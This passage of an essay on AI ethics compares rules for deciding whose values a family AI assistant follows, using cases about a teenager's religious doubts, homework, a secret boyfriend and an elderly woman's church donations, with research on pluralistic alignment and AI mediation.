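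Under the account rule, the assistant follows whoever controls the account's settings. The advantage is certainty, because a company can check who controls an account but not who is wise, mature or a good parent, and everyone knows in advance whom the assistant will follow. Many workplaces run this way. In a family, though, control may only show who happened to pay for the account.

The parent rule has the assistant follow the parent, within limits that narrow as the child matures. Article 5 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child proposes something like it, as does the "dwindling right" that Lord Fraser quoted with approval in *Gillick*. Parents usually know the child best and have to live with the result. But "the parent" may be two people who disagree. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Division of Labor and Collaboration Between Parents in Family Education*, interviewed 18 Chinese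 parents about homework in the first three grades. In ten households, only the mother supervised it. If the father in such a home sets the rules for AI and homework, the assistant is following the parent who knows less about the homework.

Under the range rule, the assistant presents the reasonable views on a question and lets each person decide. This respects both sides' ability to think, and the developer doesn't have to choose between them.

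The future rule, proposed by Joel Feinberg, protects the choices of the adult the child will become. In its most plausible version, the child should reach adulthood with a reasonable range of lives to choose from. The argument for it is that when a girl and her parents quarrel, they can easily overlook the woman she will be at thirty, who has to live with the outcome longest.

Finally, the mediation rule has the assistant help the two sides understand each other and leave the decision with them. Human mediators often follow a similar standard, which *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) describes as staying neutral and not imposing a solution. Wang and colleagues also want AI for families to put relationships ahead of automating tasks. A family has to go on living together after the essay is handed in. But if Nadia and her parents still disagree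 after talking, her parents will usually make the decision.

### What counts as a reasonable view

The range rule comes from research on pluralistic alignment, which tries to make AI systems serve people with different values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to be pluralistic:

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable.
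- A steerable model answers faithfully from a chosen outlook, such as Catholicism.
- A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

If 70 per cent of a country believed in God, a distributional model would tell about 70 per cent of the people who asked that God exists. That is useful for simulating a survey, but Nadia could ask twice and get opposite answers. The range rule asks for an Overton-pluralistic model, which should answer a question x with the whole set

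W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. So when the assistant tells Nadia that the earth is round, it doesn't have to present a flat earth as a reasonable alternative.

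Developers can probably train models to do this. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to teach even a single small model to give several perspectives. An earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to combine the models' answers.

Deciding what belongs in the set is harder. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen set produces false balance, giving a weak view the same space as a strong one. The result also depends on whose opinions count. Atheism might not qualify as reasonable in a country where nearly everyone is devout, and Nadia's parents' religion might be excluded in a very secular city. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that developers state whether they are judging by the whole population, a country or a smaller group. For a question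 like Nadia's, the developer should draw on the whole world's traditions, including her family's, however few people follow it.

### Principles that both sides could accept

Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) makes the best-known case that AI developers should look for principles that people with different values could accept as fair, rather than for the true moral theory. Gabriel doubts that any existing theory contains the whole truth, because each has implications that seem clearly wrong in some situations or leaves too much undecided. Even if somebody found the true theory, he argues, evidence and reasoning wouldn't persuade all thoughtful people to accept it, so a developer that built it into an AI would be imposing its values on everyone else.

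He discusses three ways to find them. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. A Muslim father and an atheist mother could both want the assistant never to help anyone hurt their child, he because life is sacred and she because suffering is bad. Gabriel thinks human rights may have this kind of support worldwide. But he admits that the most widely accepted rights, those against being harmed, don't settle many situations. They would help the assistant in an emergency but would be little help in deciding what to do about Nadia's classes.

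Another way to choose a rule is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. If you didn't know whether you would be Nadia or her mother, or whether you would be devout, you would have reason to reject the account rule, since you might be the one without the password. You would probably also reject a rule that let parents read every chat, and one that let teenagers use the assistant to lie to their parents. The experiment is easier to imagine for families than for most subjects because every parent has been a child.

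The third way is to combine people's views by voting or public discussion. Gabriel notes that every method of combining rankings violates at least one mild condition for being reasonable, but he thinks democratic approval can give principles a legitimacy that good arguments alone can't. One drawback in this case is that children can't vote.

Gabriel's argument starts from people who are free and equal, and an eight-year-old isn't yet free to run his own life. A devout father may also refuse to set his faith aside while he chooses principles for raising his son, since his faith tells him how to do it. Gabriel could reply that the father may keep his faith and still not expect people who don't share it to live by it. That is a good answer for the neighbours, but a less convincing one for a child he is responsible for teaching. The argument gives a developer a strong reason not to favour one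 family's values over another's, but a weaker basis for deciding how to treat the people within a family.

### What parents want from an assistant

Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, showed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot. In one, a child asks how to get round a school's block on a social platform. The parents wanted replies to suit the child's age and the family's values. Fourteen wanted the chatbot to find out what the child really wanted, fourteen wanted it to explain what was wrong with a request, and ten wanted it to refer the child to parents or family. Even parents with the same worry about an exchange often wanted different replies. Most preferred to get an alert when something looked wrong rather than monitor constantly.

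This gives the parent rule some support, but only ten parents asked the chatbot to defer to the family. Others might have agreed if someone had suggested it. The twelve exchanges were mostly about things like fires, hacking and insults. None was about religion or politics, where a request to respect family values would be much harder to meet. The researchers interviewed no children.

Parents' own habits may limit what the mediation rule can achieve. *What Parents Can See* (2026) analysed Reddit posts about AI companions, including 139 by parents. Thirty-nine per cent of the parents' posts described restricting access, 37 per cent monitoring, and 32 per cent talking about rules or risks. Only 3 per cent described using the AI with the child. Parents who post on Reddit aren't typical, and they may post mostly when something has gone wrong.

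In *More Than 1v1*, Shi and Choo (2026) suggest letting experts set limits within which each family can adapt an AI system. They used AI to analyse home videos of five families with children under three. Three speech therapists wanted labels such as "Poor" removed before parents saw the results. The parents found some of the advice accurate but "textbook-like", and wanted it to fit their child's temperament and routines. Shi and Choo worry that experts could become paternalistic, so they want families to be able to see and challenge what the experts filter out.

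This arrangement could work for the ESSAY case. Teachers know something about which kinds of help stop pupils learning, and Nadia's mother could choose how strict to be within the limits teachers set. But no profession has the same standing on whether Nadia's religion is true. A panel of priests and a panel of philosophers would set different limits, so the developer would take a side by picking the panel.

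Other designers have the assistant help the parent and leave the parent to deal with the child. *PACEE* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that coaches parents of three- to six-year-olds in talking about feelings and never talks to the child. In a trial with 16 families, children were more engaged and talked about their feelings in more depth than when their parents used an ordinary chatbot. In *Adapting AI to the Moment* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 21 parents of children aged 6 to 8 could switch six kinds of help on and off during a conversation, from suggested sentences to letting the AI speak. Parents who had helped design the system wanted the final say over which kinds it used. Both systems fit the LESSON case well, because the father would do the teaching. They are less suited to a fifteen-year-old who disagrees with her parents, because only the parents get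 coaching.

### Whether an AI can mediate

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* explains how it works. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts statements that the group might agree on, for example 32 of them. A second model predicts how each member would rank the statements, and the system combines these predictions as in a ranked-choice election. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

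Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system in experiments with 5,734 participants. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, which didn't happen when people only shared their opinions. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population produced similar results. The system's first statements gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave the minority somewhat more weight.

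Counting votes is a strange way to settle a family argument. If Nadia's parents agree, they outvote her two to one. With three siblings on her side, the children would win four to two, but neither result shows who ought to decide. The family might also agree on a statement such as "We all want Nadia to take religion seriously" without settling whether she will go to class next week. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. In a family, that side matters more than an agreed statement, and a mother can approve a well-written compromise without having listened to her daughter.

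Hale and Gratch tried mediation on an angrier kind of dispute. They had 164 people play an online seller whose customer, played by an AI, claims to have received the wrong basketball jersey. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human one, and some had none. A language model scored the emotion in each message from 0 to 1. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator stepped in to 0.18 afterwards, while human mediators produced no significant fall. Someone walked away from 47 per cent of the disputes with an AI mediator, 58 per cent of those with a human mediator and 54 per cent of those with none, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

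So an AI might calm Nadia and her father without getting them to agree. The AI mediator also suggested trade-offs far more often than the human mediators did. That could help with the classes, since Nadia could attend every other week, but her father can't compromise on his belief in God in the same way. The mediators could also see both sides' private priorities, which an assistant at home should see only if both sides agree to share them. None of these experiments tested an AI mediating between a parent and a teenager, who can't just walk away from each other.

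An assistant usually hears from one person at a time, so it may be more useful before the conversation than during it. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes an AI system that prepares people for mediation, a step human mediators often skip for lack of time. It also compares the system with a human mediator in a conflict between roommates. Nadia could use an assistant this way to work out what her parents are likely to say, and her parents could do the same for her.

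### The rules applied

The table shows what the assistant would do under each rule. It assumes that the father in the LESSON case uses his own account, that Nadia's mother controls the account Nadia uses, and that the aunt controls the grandmother's. The last row gives the answers argued for in this and earlier sections.

| Rule | LESSON | ESSAY | DOUBT | SECRET | GRANDMOTHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
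| Speaker | Teach it the father's way | Help draft | Answer, and argue Nadia's side | Help hide the boyfriend, with an alibi if she wants one | Discourage the giving, until the grandmother says otherwise |
| Account | Teach it the father's way | Refuse | Answer only as her mother allows | Refuse, and tell her mother if she asks | Discourage the giving |
| Parent | Teach it the father's way | Give her mother's view some weight | Answer, but let her parents decide about classes for now | Don't help her hide it | No answer |
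| Range | Add other views | Give both views of cheating | Give the case for and against | Give the arguments for and against telling | Give the arguments for and against giving |
| Future | Teach it, but leave a way out | Help in ways that build her skills | Answer, with no clear advice on classes | Little to say | No answer |
| Mediation | Help father and son talk | Help Nadia and her mother talk | Help her prepare to talk to her parents | Encourage her to tell them | Help the aunt raise her worry openly |
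| Verdict | Help, but answer the boy's own questions truthfully | Say who profits, and offer ways to get help with less AI | Answer honestly and help her make her case | Keep the secret, but invent no alibi | Refuse to steer her |

In the LESSON case, the range rule conflicts with the parent rule. Taken literally, it would add Buddhism and atheism to a lesson for an eight-year-old whose father asked for one religion. Steerable pluralism would give the father the lesson he asked for, so if a developer promises him a "pluralistic" assistant, he can't tell which lesson to expect. The range rule works better when the boy himself asks whether everyone believes this.

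The future rule may favor Nadia's mother in the ESSAY case, even though it is meant to protect Nadia's choices. If an assistant drafts all her essays, she may reach eighteen unable to write one. Letting it draft a single essay does little harm, and at fifteen she can judge that for herself, but letting it draft a whole year of them is a bigger decision.

The account rule does worst in the DOUBT case, because what Nadia could learn about religion would depend on who set up the subscription. The future rule lets her ask, but it doesn't help decide whether she should stay in the classes, since staying and leaving can each close off a way of life.

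In the SECRET case, an assistant following the speaker rule would write a false alibi, and one following the account rule would inform on the daughter. The mediation rule is kinder than either, but it depends on her parents being safe to tell.

### The grandmother's donations

In the GRANDMOTHER case, the aunt wants the assistant to discourage a 79-year-old woman from giving to her church. The parent rule and the future rule don't apply, because the grandmother is already an adult. Under either the speaker rule or the account rule, the assistant would do what the aunt wants.

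In England and Wales, by contrast, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that a person aged 16 or over can make her own decisions unless someone establishes that she can't. Her age or an unwise decision isn't enough to show that she lacks capacity. Others must take all practicable steps to help her decide before they treat her as unable to.

She would lack capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain left her unable to understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it or communicate a decision. The test applies to one decision at a time, so she might be unable to manage a portfolio of shares but able to decide to put £20 in the collection every Sunday.

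Under *Gillick*, a girl under 16 has to show that she understands a treatment before she can agree to it. The grandmother is presumed able to make decisions about money, so if the aunt thinks her mother no longer can, the aunt has to prove it, and saying so in a chat isn't enough.

Managing the account doesn't change this, because the grandmother presumably let her daughter do it to be spared the passwords.

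Even legal authority wouldn't give the aunt what she is asking for. Under the Act, the grandmother could sign a lasting power of attorney that lets the aunt manage her money, and she could cancel it while she had capacity. If the grandmother lost capacity, the aunt would have to act in her best interests and consider her past and present wishes, beliefs and values. The Act lets an attorney continue reasonable gifts to a charity the person used to support. If the aunt stopped the donations because she disliked the church, she would be replacing her mother's values with her own.

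The assistant should therefore refuse to steer the grandmother. She would hear her daughter's opinion from something she thinks is impartial, so she would have no reason to be on her guard. If the aunt has already put the instruction in the account's settings, the assistant should ignore it. If the grandmother asks whether anyone has told the assistant what to say about her church, it should tell her.

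The assistant can still help the aunt, and it might begin by asking what worries her. If she dislikes what the church teaches, she can tell her mother, who is free to disagree. If she has noticed that the heating is off, the assistant can help her raise the subject without accusing anyone and suggest that they go through the bills together. The assistant should also help the grandmother with a budget if she asks how much she can afford to give, as it would help anyone else. If she asks it to remind her of a monthly limit, it should, because the limit would be her own.

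The answer changes if someone is exploiting her. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman gave a large sum to the head of a religious sisterhood she had joined and promised to obey. The Court of Appeal accepted that such a gift could be the result of undue influence, but she had waited too long to get her money back. If the grandmother writes that her pastor wants her savings by Friday and has told her not to tell her family, the assistant should warn her that people get cheated this way, even if her daughter has never asked it for anything. It should urge her to wait and to speak to her bank or someone else outside the church.

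### A combined rule

Each of the six rules treats following someone's values as a single act. An assistant that separates the acts involved can decide for each one whose values to follow.

| Act | Whose values the assistant follows | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out instructions | The speaker's | No serious harm, and no deceiving people who will rely on what it writes |
| Giving moral content | The outlook the speaker asks for, or otherwise the range of reasonable views | No falsehoods, though a parent may choose what goes into a young child's lesson |
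| Enforcing limits | For a minor, the parent's, and less so as the child matures. For an adult, her own | The child can see the limits, and they don't block crisis help or honest answers |
| Disclosing | Those of the person who confided in it | It may tell someone who can help if there is serious danger, and says so in advance |
| Shaping someone's values | Nobody's in secret | Parents may teach openly, and family members may try to persuade one another |

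If these answers conflict, preventing serious danger comes first, then honesty, then a parent's limits, then the speaker's instructions.

In the SECRET case, Nadia's instruction gets her an explanation of phone locks, but not an alibi that her parents would rely on. In the GRANDMOTHER case, the aunt is the speaker and controls the account, but the ban on secret shaping still stops her. The combined rule also gives the right verdict in the other cases, but this is weak evidence for it because those verdicts helped shape the rule, and a new case would be a better test.

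Daniel is thirteen and belongs to a small, close religious community. Over eight months, he asks an assistant several hundred questions about his religion. It answers honestly, explains what believers would say, and sometimes suggests that he talk to his father or to a teacher he likes. He always says he will do it later. By the end, he has stopped believing, has told nobody, and talks to the assistant more than to anyone else. His parents find out when he refuses to pray at dinner.

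The combined rule allowed every one of those answers. Nobody told the assistant to change Daniel's beliefs, he was never in danger, and he broke no limit his parents had set. Yet even someone who thinks he was right to stop believing would see that something went wrong. He went through one of the biggest changes of his life without the help of anyone who loves him, and his parents never had a chance to answer his questions. The rule applies to one answer at a time, so it doesn't account for the combined effect of hundreds of answers.

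The obvious fixes conflict with other parts of the rule. Alerting his parents would betray his confidence over a change of belief, and giving him vaguer answers would be less honest. If the assistant refused to continue until he had spoken to someone, he could open a different assistant. It would do better to tell him that he has been asking about this for months without mentioning anyone he has talked to, and offer to help him choose someone to talk to, though he could say no.

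Many devout parents would reject the combined rule because of cases like Daniel's, which they see as the main danger. They would point out that the rule treats a risk of suicide as an emergency but the loss of a soul as a difference of opinion. They could accept its rules on limits and alerts and still want an assistant that sends religious questions back to the family. Matthew Clayton, by contrast, would object that the rule lets an assistant help a father raise his son in a religion. Anyone who agrees with John Holt that children should have adults' rights would object to the parental limits.

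Developers might reject it because it is hard to build. The assistant would have to judge maturity and danger from text, and ChatGPT's safety alerts have already failed in tests. The account rule would be much easier to program and check. These are good reasons to handle limits and alerts through fixed settings and trained reviewers as far as possible. The difficulty of judging from text doesn't count against the ban on secret shaping, since an assistant can refuse the aunt without knowing the grandmother's state of mind.
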